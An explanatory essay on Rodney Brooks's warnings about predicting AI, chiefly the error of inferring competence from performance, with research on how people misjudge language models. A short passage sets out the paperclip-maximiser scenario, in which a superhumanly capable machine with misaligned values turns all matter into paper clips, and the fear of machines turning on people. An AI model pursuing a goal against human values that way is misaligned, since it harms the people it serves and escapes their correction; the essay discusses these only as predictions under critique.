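# Rodney Brooks's Warnings about Predicting AI: Performance and Competence, Suitcase Words, Exponentials and Magic

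## Brooks's 2017 list of errors

Rodney Brooks is an Australian roboticist who ran the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for ten years and co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In the essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) listed seven errors that, in his view, lead people to mispredict AI, mostly by expecting too much of it too soon. On 1 January 2018 he followed the essay with dated predictions of his own, which he has scored in public every January since. When he wrote the list, the AI systems in the news labelled photographs and played board games. Chatbots that can converse on nearly any subject came about five years later, so he wrote his warnings without having seen that kind of system.

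### A builder of robots

Brooks studied pure mathematics at Flinders University in South Australia and earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981. According to his MIT CSAIL biography page, *Rodney Brooks*, he joined MIT's faculty in 1984 and from 1997 to 2007 directed its AI laboratory and then its larger successor, CSAIL. For much of that time he was also iRobot's chief technology officer. His next company, Rethink Robotics, designed robots to work alongside people and closed thirteen months after he wrote the essay. In 2019 he founded Robust.AI with Anthony Jules. Winn (2026), in *Helping robots fit into the human workplace*, likens the company's robot, Carter, to a utility cart on wheels, which warehouse workers can push or pull in any direction with one hand.

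Brooks therefore had a financial stake in robots while he urged people to expect less of them. In a 2018 interview for Econlib, he told the economist Russ Roberts that he would be much richer if even 1 percent of what believers in imminent superintelligence thought about present-day AI were true.

Brooks's view of intelligence goes back to an argument of the 1980s, when most AI researchers treated intelligence as the manipulation of symbols. In their approach, a perception module would describe the scene (a box, some bananas, the bananas above the box), and a central reasoning program would work out what to do. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system needs a connection to the physical world through sensors and motors, and that once it has one, it has little need for an internal description. "The world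 is its own best model," he wrote, because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out. The robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks*, credited the phrase with laying the foundations for modern physical AI.

The robots followed the theory closely. Herbert wandered around offices at MIT and stole empty soda cans from people's desks. The part of its program that found cans sent no message to the arm. It drove the body until the arm lined up with the can. The arm's program began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and closed the hand when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it. Another vision program, written by the group for a later robot, followed moving things around a room, including a trash can on a string and a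 pink plastic flamingo. Brooks noted that nothing in the program corresponded to an identifiable object, yet an observer would certainly have thought that the robot was following one. People who build such machines see how much an onlooker reads into behaviour, and Brooks's 2017 warning about inferring competence from performance is close to the same observation.

Brooks also argued from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Nearly all the time between went into evolving creatures that could move about, sense their surroundings and stay alive, so he concluded that this is the hard part of intelligence and that language and reasoning are "rather simple" once it is in place. He rejected the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and researchers could start with them, because symbol-based mobile robots performed worse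 than his own. That reading has much better support now than it had in 1990, because language models became fluent without bodies. Brooks has kept to his view, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a recent post in which Brooks republished his 2011 paper on the case for embodied intelligence.

### The essay and the AI of its time

The essay came out on Brooks's blog on 7 September 2017, in a series that Brooks (2017), in *Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, designed so that people could read each piece alone. Two news items of that week had set him off. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had argued in the *New York Times* against treating AI as a threat to human existence, which Brooks applauded. MarketWatch had reported that robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years, and its chart appeared to cut a million American grounds and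 maintenance workers to 50,000. Brooks asked how many robots were doing that work at the time and answered: zero. (A reader objected that robotic lawnmowers had been on sale for years. Brooks replied that mowing a home lawn is a much smaller job than groundskeeping.)

MIT Technology Review published a shorter version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, on 6 October 2017. It keeps all seven errors but cuts most of what Brooks had written about the predictions he was attacking, including some statements that matter for judging how sceptical he is.

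Both versions assume some knowledge of machine learning, in which engineers make a program from examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit the examples. In deep learning, the program is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units in layers. Brooks explained to Roberts in the Econlib interview that "deep" refers only to the number of layers, twelve rather than three. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer, reason or act. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools to finish a task. Researchers score and compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

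In 2014 Google showed a program that captioned photographs, and in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Home speech assistants such as Amazon's Echo were the everyday success of the time, and Brooks credited machine learning for them in *Machine Learning Explained*. Each of these systems did one kind of job, and a new job required new training data and a lot of new engineering. By late 2026 a single language model can discuss a photograph, translate a letter and write a program, and agents do long stretches of software work. Carter, which Winn described in November 2026, has an AI vision system and follows directions that workers give by gesture.

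### Four kinds of prediction

Brooks sorts the predictions he objects to into four groups. One is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means machines that operate in the world much as living beings do, with a continuing existence of their own. He calls such machines "agents", a use of the word that predates its application to language models with tools. He had always worked in AI in order to build them, but he thought that research towards them was mostly stuck on problems of reasoning and common sense that were at least fifty years old.

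The Singularity is the idea that AI will outdo people at AI research, improve itself on ever faster computers and take the world past the point where anyone can foresee what comes next. Brooks gave two signs that this was far off. No program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. And researchers trying to simulate the worm *C. elegans* were not yet halfway there by their own account, although biologists had known the wiring of its 302 neurons for about thirty years. The first sign no longer holds, because language models now routinely write and correct software. That does not settle whether the Singularity is near, since original research requires more than competent programming.

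Predictions about misaligned values concern machines that are superhumanly good at getting things done but do not share human values. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which converts all available matter into them. Brooks thinks such a machine could never exist, because if it were clever enough to subvert human society, it would understand the trouble it was causing. His opponents can answer that a machine could understand the harm and cause it anyway, a possibility his objection does not address. He is equally skeptical of researchers who want mathematical proof that an AI system's goals match people's. He points out that large teams cannot prove that a program of 1,000 lines is safe from hackers, and that people lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them.

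Brooks spends the least time on the idea that machines will come to dislike people and set out to destroy them. He treats it as a Hollywood fantasy that goes back to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and he considers it "even wronger" than the idea of misaligned values. He sets military robots aside as a separate issue.

### The seven errors

Brooks says that all seven errors distort all four kinds of prediction, and he labels each error with the kinds he thinks it distorts most.

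| Error | What people do | Where it does most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Over- and underestimating | They expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. | All four |
| Imagining magic | They credit a future machine with powers that have no known limits, so that no evidence can count against the claim. | The Singularity, misaligned values, hostile machines |
| Performance versus competence | They see a system do one task and assume the wider ability that a person who did the task would have. | General AI, the Singularity, misaligned values |
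| Suitcase words | They hear a word such as "learn" and take it to mean everything it means for people. | General AI, the Singularity |
| Exponentials | They assume that a quantity which has doubled regularly will go on doubling. | General AI and, above all, the Singularity |
| Hollywood scenarios | They picture today's world with one new invention in it and everything else unchanged. | Misaligned values, hostile machines |
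| Speed of deployment | They expect new AI to spread as fast as an update to a website, although factories and vehicles last for decades. | The Singularity, misaligned values, hostile machines |

Brooks explains several of the errors with examples: a photograph of a Frisbee game, the memory capacity of successive iPods, and Isaac Newton holding an iPhone.

Brooks applies six of the seven labels to the Singularity, more than to any other prediction. He applies four to general AI. One is the general error of over- and underestimating, and the other three concern how people interpret the evidence of existing systems: what a performance implies, what a word means, and where a trend is going. Later events can therefore test his doubts about general AI more readily than his doubts about hostile machines, which rest on how people imagine a distant future. The labels are rough, though. Brooks does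 not apply the magic label to general AI, yet he complains in the text that he meets magical arguments whenever he debates whether to fear "just plain AGI".

Brooks uses "over- and underestimating" for the pattern described by Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's main example is the satellite navigation system GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to help it place bombs precisely, nearly cancelled the programme several times, and first used it in combat in 1991. GPS now helps to keep the American electricity grid synchronised and guides the planting of crops, uses that its designers never considered. Brooks expects AI to follow the same course, with a large effect that arrives late. The law gives no dates, however, and Brooks himself asks how long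 the long term is. Until someone answers, both an early disappointment and a late success fit the law. One reader of the essay also noticed that a believer in exponentials would predict the same slow start followed by growth beyond all expectation. GPS does not need that explanation, since people can keep finding new uses for a finished system without anything doubling, but Brooks's warning against underestimating long-run effects is still in tension with his warning against expecting exponential growth.

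The Hollywood error takes its name from films like *Bicentennial Man*, in which a family owns a talking humanoid robot and the father still reads a printed newspaper at breakfast. Brooks argues that before any machine wanted to be rid of people there would be belligerent ones, and before those, grumpy and merely annoying ones, and that people would change both the machines and the world around them along the way. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a superintelligence arrives overnight, but it assumes that the bad behavior is visible at each stage and that the stages are far enough apart for people to respond.

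### What the list can establish

Brooks says the seven errors affect "the assessments about timescales for and likelihood of" the four scenarios. They are errors of reasoning. If someone predicts general AI by 2030 because computer chips have kept improving, Brooks can show that the reasoning is bad, but general AI may still arrive by then for some other reason. He recommends using the list to check pundits' arguments, in which he says he can always find two, three or four of the errors.

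Brooks writes of general AI, "Of course this is possible in principle," and says he would never have gone into the field otherwise. When a reader recalled being told as a boy that the universe had too few electrons for a thinking machine, Brooks replied that he liked to think he was one himself. He questions whether people are clever enough to build one. Elsewhere he sounds more sceptical, writing in the passage on magic that nobody knows whether general AI "can even exist" and in the comments that there is no evidence that superintelligent machines are possible. The magazine version keeps the "can even exist" remark but omits the statement that general AI is possible in principle, so Brooks seems more sceptical there than on the blog.

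Brooks's own forecast needs support from outside the list. He told Roberts that superintelligence might take hundreds of years, based on his forty years of working in AI and seeing how hard each small step had been. He suggested that people who think the field is closing in on it are like people who watch someone build ladders and conclude that the moon is getting nearer. His experience gives this judgment some weight, but experience had not helped the field foresee deep learning. Brooks said in the same interview that its main ideas dated from the 1980s, alongside perhaps a hundred others that looked no worse, and that nobody could tell which would succeed. If breakthroughs are that hard to foresee, it is hard to justify a confident prediction of either a long or a short wait. The list also omits the mistake of calling something far off just before it happens. Brooks partly admits this gap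 when he quotes Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished elderly scientist who declares something impossible is very probably wrong, and remarks that he should perhaps be wary of it himself.

The sharpest exchange in the comments was about the burden of proof. A reader wrote that similar arguments could be used to dismiss global warming, and that cars had replaced horse-drawn carriages in under two decades. The reader worried that a society that waits for evidence will be unprepared when the change comes. Brooks replied that there had long been data for global warming and that there was none for superintelligence. People can imagine any number of horrible futures, he wrote, and if they must take each one seriously without evidence they will be "frozen by fears". Faultless reasoning about Moore's law or the word "learn" would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much evidence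 of a danger people need before they act.

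## Inferring competence from performance

Nearly everyone can judge other people's abilities from small samples of behaviour, and the judgements are usually good. The third error on Brooks's list begins with this skill. In one of his examples, a visitor to a foreign city asks a stranger for directions. The stranger answers confidently in the visitor's own language and the directions seem to make sense, so the visitor also asks how to pay for the bus. People generalise from failures too. In another example, a customer in a large hardware store asks where the electrical fittings are, and a clerk sends the customer to an aisle of garden tools. The customer concludes that the clerk does not know the store's layout at all, and will ask somebody else about bathroom fixtures.

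In these examples, performance is how well the stranger or the clerk does one observed task. Competence, in Brooks's sense, is the wider set of related things that a person who does the task can be expected to do. The observer recalls what else people who can do the task can usually do, and assumes the performer can do those things too. Brooks objects that observers reason the same way about machines, even though what they recall is about people.

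His main example is a photograph. If a person says it shows people playing Frisbee in the park, listeners assume that the person also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far one can throw it, whether one can eat it and whether a three-month-old baby could play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 routinely produced the same caption, but they could not answer those questions or even take them as input, because they could only label images. The caption was equally good evidence of what was in the photograph whether it came from a person or a program, but the program's caption provided none of the strong evidence of further ability that the person's did.

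Brooks did not think this made the programs useless. A search engine shows several images and lets the user choose, so the labels need not be right every time. His example is now dated, because language models that accept photographs can answer questions like his, but people can still make the same inference about a newer system and a harder task.

### Why the inference works for people

People who do well at one task tend to do well at many others, partly because the tasks draw on shared knowledge. Someone who recognises a game of Frisbee has probably watched or played one, and learned the shape and use of the disc by doing so. Sometimes one task also includes most of another. Brooks notes that someone who can drive a manual car can almost certainly drive an automatic, but he might not expect a North American who drives an automatic to be able to drive a manual.

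How much one performance reveals about another depends on the correlation between them. Suppose an employer tests a large group of applicants in mental arithmetic and proofreading, and the scores on both tests follow a bell curve. The correlation is 0 if the scores are unrelated, 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step, and negative if people who are good at one task tend to be bad at the other. An applicant at the 95th percentile in arithmetic is about 1.645 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above average. The best estimate of the same applicant's distance above average in proofreading is 1.645 multiplied by the correlation. If the correlation is 0.6, the estimate is about 0.99 standard deviations above average, which is near the 84th percentile.

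| Correlation between the two abilities | Expected percentile in proofreading | Chance of being above average in proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93rd | over 99% |
| 0.6 | 84th | 89% |
| 0.3 | 69th | 70% |
| 0 | 50th | 50% |

If the correlation is 0.6, the applicant's arithmetic score is useful to the employer, though about one in nine applicants with that score will still be below average at proofreading. If the correlation is zero, the score doesn't help, and the employer's best guess is that the applicant is average at proofreading.

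A correlation describes the group in which it was measured. If the employer gives the arithmetic test to a pocket calculator, the calculator will beat every applicant, but the correlation of 0.6 won't help predict whether it can proofread. This misleads nobody. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) points out that calculators are very unlike people, yet people rely on them without hesitation because they behave as expected. A language model is easier to misjudge because it answers in the kind of prose that, until recently, only people wrote.

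Teachers faced this problem early. In Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, a blog post that takes up Brooks's distinction, an academic describes getting ChatGPT to write a paragraph on a theory of how people make sense of events, an invented case to illustrate it, and a statement of the research method that had supposedly produced the case. The academic would once have taken such writing from a student as a sign that the student had read and understood the source, but now wants to judge only work that students produce offline.

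Brooks concludes that "Human style generalizations just do not apply" to machines. He may mean only that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in the same way in machines, so someone has to measure the correlations in machines separately. He may also mean that a machine's abilities are not correlated at all. This was true of a program that could only label, but whether it is true of systems that do many things will be unknown until someone tests many of them on many tasks. Their abilities could be more closely correlated than people's.

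### What people infer from a model's answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalise about machines, whereas Brooks gave no such measurements. They asked each respondent how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed how a model had answered a different question and let the respondent revise the estimate. The 16,347 questions, spread over 79 tasks, came from MMLU, a benchmark covering academic and practical subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of tasks meant to be difficult for language models.

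When the researchers paired questions at random in a pilot survey, most people did not change their estimates. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used its predictions over seven rounds to favour those pairs in the survey. They collected 18,972 examples of people generalising or not generalising. BERT became fairly good at predicting when someone would revise an estimate, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that used only whether the earlier answer was correct scored 0.60.

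People responded more to mistakes than to successes. BERT estimated that the average chance of someone revising their view was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. A right answer to an easy question did little to raise people's confidence about a hard one, but a wrong answer lowered it. These respondents behaved rather like Brooks's customer in the hardware store. They were more discriminating than the people he describes who hear of one success and assume general competence.

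Even selective generalisations can be wrong, and Vafa and colleagues explain how this could make a better model less useful. Suppose two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries the weaker model learns that it can only do arithmetic, uses it only for that, and always gets the right answer. A user who tries the stronger model may conclude that it can do mathematics in general. If that user's questions are then split equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong.

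To test whether real models mislead people in this way, the researchers put the questions to eight of them. They drew 500 pairs of questions and used BERT to estimate what a person would believe after seeing a model's answer to one question in each pair. They then compared that belief with whether the model got the other question right. They repeated the scoring for users with different tolerance for mistakes. A user who relies on a model only when at least 99 percent sure of it in effect treats a wrong answer as 99 times as important as a right one. The table gives the scores of five of the models. A higher score means people's beliefs fitted the model better.

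| Model | User acts at 50% confidence | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, ranks first when right and wrong answers matter equally and last when wrong answers matter far more. This can happen because a strong model is more likely to get the first question right, which raises people's confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones. Users more often see a weak model make a mistake at the start, which makes them wary.

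The reversal is small, though, and the table in the paper gives no margins of error. The paper's conclusion, that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to ask them, is also broader than what the score measures. Vafa and colleagues divide each model's result by the best result it could have had, which removes the credit for making fewer mistakes. At the 99 percent setting, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. People doubt GPT-4 slightly less than they doubt Alpaca on those questions, but they would also get fewer wrong answers from it. The calculus example proves that a stronger model can do worse in use, but the measurements show only that people may be a little worse at telling where a stronger model will fail.

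Brooks assumes that people apply to machines what they know about people. A 2023 experiment suggests that they may expect a machine's abilities to be even more closely related than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every twelve questions, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Participants who saw the true scores after each set still expected the AI's scores in the four subjects to be much more closely correlated than a person's, and they underestimated the gap between its best and worst subjects.

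They had been given no reason to think so, because the researchers had chosen language models subject by subject to match the scores of real people, which made the AI's results about as uneven as a person's. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how closely any single model's abilities are connected. It also covered only trivia and was run in January 2023, when few people had much experience with language models.

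People also seem to judge a machine by what they find hard. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found in laboratory experiments that people draw strong conclusions about an AI's ability from its failures at tasks that are easy for humans and its successes at tasks that are hard for humans. This reasoning is sensible for human drivers, since someone who can drive a manual car can also drive an automatic. But an AI's failure at an easy task need not mean that it performs poorly overall, and people who assume that it does may turn down a useful tool. The paper also found evidence of this tendency in a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice.

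Anthis and colleagues expected to find the same effect in 2026 but mostly did not. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw errors on easy diagrams and those who saw them on hard ones (23 cents against 25), but their answers to a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be did.

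One explanation the researchers consider is that people do not mind an unhumanlike pattern of errors if they can see the pattern. People in this experiment could see it because the diagrams were all of one kind, the tool failed at one end of the range, and participants got a summary before they bid. The pattern is seldom this clear in everyday use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the observation that a small change in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and that users cannot see in advance where a model is reliable. The diagram experiment is also a poor test of Brooks's claim, because participants did not have to infer the tool's competence at one kind of task from its performance on another.

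### Chomsky's distinction and the failed test

Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance to linguistics in 1965, long before Brooks used the words with a different meaning. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does with that knowledge on a given occasion. A native speaker of English may say "I swimmed yesterday" and still know how to conjugate the verb. Listeners who know the grammar still lose track of a sentence with three nested clauses, because their memory is limited. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge itself.

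Brooks discusses inferring from a system's performance on one task how well it will do on others, while Chomsky distinguishes a single ability from the behaviour that may or may not reveal it. The two are related because the knowledge behind one performance often makes others possible. For example, a person's knowledge of Frisbees lets them both write the caption and answer the questions. Chomsky's distinction also implies that a system may fail a test despite having the ability, a warning missing from Brooks's section on performance.

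Psychologists who study infants have long had to distinguish what infants know from what they can do. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. Yet when they watch a puppet show in which an object floats without support, they stare at it for longer than at an object resting on a surface, as if surprised. Firestone infers that they know about gravity and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

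He asks for the same care with machines, and most of his cases come from image recognition. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make a program mistake a cat for a dog, and researchers had taken this to show an astonishing difference between human and machine vision. One team ran the images through a model of the human retina before giving them to the program. The changes then had to be larger to fool the program, and they made the cat look like a dog to people too. Some programs also label certain meaningless patterns with great confidence, for example as a crossword puzzle. These programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, with options such as "bagel" and "starfish". People then agreed with the program more often than chance.

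Sometimes a fair comparison confirms a difference in competence. Children who grow up around English speakers learn to talk and chimpanzees do not, but a chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone thinks the image-recognition networks of his day had a real gap in competence too. Nine of them learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

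Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the argument to language models. A student can pass an exam by cheating without knowing the subject, or panic and fail despite knowing it. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models look almost exclusively for the equivalent of cheating. They suspect that this focus comes from a reasonable wish to resist hype, but they consider it a bias in its own right.

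They describe several ways a model can fail a test of something it can do. For example, the test may also require a second skill. Hu and Frank, whose work they cite, asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank also checked directly which sentence a model assigned a higher probability. Models often did better on the direct check, because a model can favour the grammatical sentence and still be bad at answering questions about grammar.

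A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Many models do far better if they write out intermediate steps before they answer. One experimental model that works through its steps internally answered a question about glow sticks and jars wrongly after a few steps and correctly after more. Two processes inside a model may also interfere with each other. A small network trained to do clock arithmetic developed a general method while memorised answers were still spoiling its results.

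Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the related mistake of dismissing a machine's success because the machine did not reach it in the human way. A program that looks up sums in an enormous table cannot add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. But they argue that a network that has learned a general method can add, even if no person has ever added that way.

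The same allowances also have to be made for people and machines. When people make grammatical slips, linguists dismiss them as mere performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether researchers can then count every slip by a model as evidence that it does not know the grammar. Firestone gives the example of a scoring system that rates machines by how closely their behaviour and internal activity match those of human adults. He notes that a small child would almost certainly get a low score for behaviour, "despite having a real human brain".

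### Telling the two errors apart

AI forecasters need to know whether a test result overstates or understates a system's competence. If the system passed by some trick, people will expect related abilities too soon. If it failed because of an obstacle that engineers can remove, by giving it a tool or more time to work, people will expect the ability too late.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that neither success nor failure on a single test proves whether a system has an ability. To decide between two explanations of a result, researchers have to change the test in a way that should affect the result under one explanation but not the other.

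One way to check a suspicious success is to remove whatever else could have produced the right answer. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that successfully identified malignant skin cancers in photographs, but relied partly on rulers, which appeared less often in pictures of harmless growths. Testing it on photographs with the rulers cropped out would show how much it could tell from the skin. The next step is to test related abilities directly, as Brooks does with his questions about Frisbees, rather than assume the system has them.

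When researchers suspect that an obstacle caused a failure, they have to remove the obstacle without giving away the answer. One of Millière and Rathkopf's cases comes close to an ideal experiment. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples before the test, they did as well as people or better. The models also went on to handle sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced. That result, and the fact that the people had been trained too, weakens the objection that the examples taught the models the skill.

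Millière and Rathkopf think that the most direct evidence comes from looking inside a model for the cause of a failure. But they acknowledge that researchers can find what looks like the right mechanism in a network even when it contributes little to the network's behaviour. To check, researchers would need to switch the mechanism off and see whether the behaviour changes.

There also has to be a limit to such excuses, because a determined defender can always suggest one more obstacle. Nim's teachers identified the vocal tract as an obstacle in advance, found a way around it and gave him a fair chance to learn, but he still did not acquire the grammar. That did not prove that no chimpanzee could ever learn a language, but it made it much less plausible that the vocal tract had been the only obstacle.

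## Language models that perform well and fail on related tasks

Brooks applied his warning to chatbots in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, published in March 2023, days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Many people had taken ChatGPT as a sign that general AI was about to arrive, and he called this a clear case of mistaking performance for competence. He wrote that a program's competence may be "extraordinarily narrow, in a way that would never happen with a ...".

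As evidence, Brooks contrasted two exchanges posted online, in which ChatGPT was quick and funny, with others that critics had collected, in which it failed at things anyone that witty could do. In an example from the economist Gary Smith, the user tells ChatGPT that a table did not fit in a car because it was too small, and asks what was too small. ChatGPT answers that the table was. It then agrees that a smaller car could help, but in the same reply recommends a car with enough space for the table.

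Brooks himself got a clear but wrong answer from ChatGPT to a programming question. He has worked for over thirty years on a software system whose compiler writes machine instructions into memory and then runs them. His usual way of making that memory runnable stopped working when he moved the system from an older Macintosh to one with Apple's M1 chip. The journalist John Markoff suggested that he ask ChatGPT, which produced several clear paragraphs on how to do it "on an M1 Macintosh". They described exactly what Brooks had been doing on the old machine for a decade, which didn't work on the new one.

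Brooks's 2017 warning was against assuming that a system has an ability nobody has tested. He went further when he explained these failures, writing that GPT models cannot reason and have no model of the world, only correlations between words. His evidence was a few failures that people had gone looking for, and he did not count how often the same models got such questions right. Anyone who concludes from the table and the car that a model cannot handle spatial questions at all is generalising in the same way as the customer in the hardware store.

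In May 2023 Glenn Zorpette interviewed Brooks for *IEEE Spectrum* under the headline "Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already". *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize*, by Tangermann, quotes Brooks's remark there that language models are good at what an answer "should sound like", which is different from what it should be. Brooks also said that ChatGPT answers with complete confidence and that "half the time, it's completely wrong", a line Mendes (2023) quotes in *Interesting read*. "Half the time" was an impression, and he gave no tally. KOAA's *Researcher Rodney Brooks says current AI intelligence is overrated* reports that he conceded the models were "a little surprising". He took their success as a sign that much of human language is rote.

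Brooks wrote that for a smart person who checks a language model's output, unreliable advice is better than none. As an example, he described how Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked an early version of a model for software libraries that might suit a project, and got started faster even when the suggestions were imperfect. Brooks expected any dependable application to need tight restrictions until 2030, though he asked himself whether he was just a "grumpy old guy" who had seen too many waves of hype. OpenAI's own documents supported his caution, warning that GPT-4 still made up facts, often more convincingly than earlier models.

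A field experiment later that year suggests that a smart person is less of a safeguard than Brooks hoped. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes how 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic work, some of them with GPT-4. On eighteen product-development tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12 percent more tasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced better results. On a different business problem, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. The researchers had designed that problem so that GPT-4 would go wrong unless someone read the interview notes carefully. The result therefore shows that professionals can fail to notice when a task is outside what a model does well, but not how often they would meet such a task in ordinary work.

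People also misjudge where fluent language is useful. In 2024, according to Slashdot's *MIT robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks on generative AI*, someone suggested to Brooks that his company's warehouse robots should take directions through a language model. He replied that this would slow them down, because robots with 10,000 orders to ship in two hours need a stream of data from the warehouse software.

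### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Anecdotes cannot show how often a model lacks an ability that its other answers suggest. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often this happens. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A student who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can detect the misunderstanding with a few questions.

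The paper formally defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible use of the concept as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f\** on all of *S* must be *f\**. A language model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if its interpretation agrees with *f\** on all of *S* but differs from it somewhere else.

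Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that an exam written for people is valid for language models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A model could misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, and the exam would still work if every such misunderstanding led to a wrong answer on the exam.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also apply it. Seven models each defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples under extra constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly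 but filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers about concepts that a model had defined correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent in the first column of figures.

| Model | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
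| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 28 | 40 | 40 |

The paper itself reports 55 percent for judging examples because it doubles the error rate on that task, so that guessing scores 100. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger, and halves them. But it also halves the figures for writing and editing, which the paper had not doubled. Without the doubling, a model that could define a concept still misapplied it more than a quarter of the time.

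The post's better objection is that students memorise definitions for exams and cannot use them, so it is doubtful that a person who can define a concept can also apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues write that no human would give the combination of answers that GPT-4o gave about the rhyme scheme, but they tested no people. They argue from selected examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. They also concede that a student may need to use the quadratic formula, not just recite it, to show that they understand it. In a further analysis they therefore required a model to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, and found that this improved its later answers only modestly. This answers part of the objection, because the models' trouble went beyond having memorised a definition. But without a human comparison, nobody can say how much of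 the gap between defining and applying concepts is peculiar to machines.

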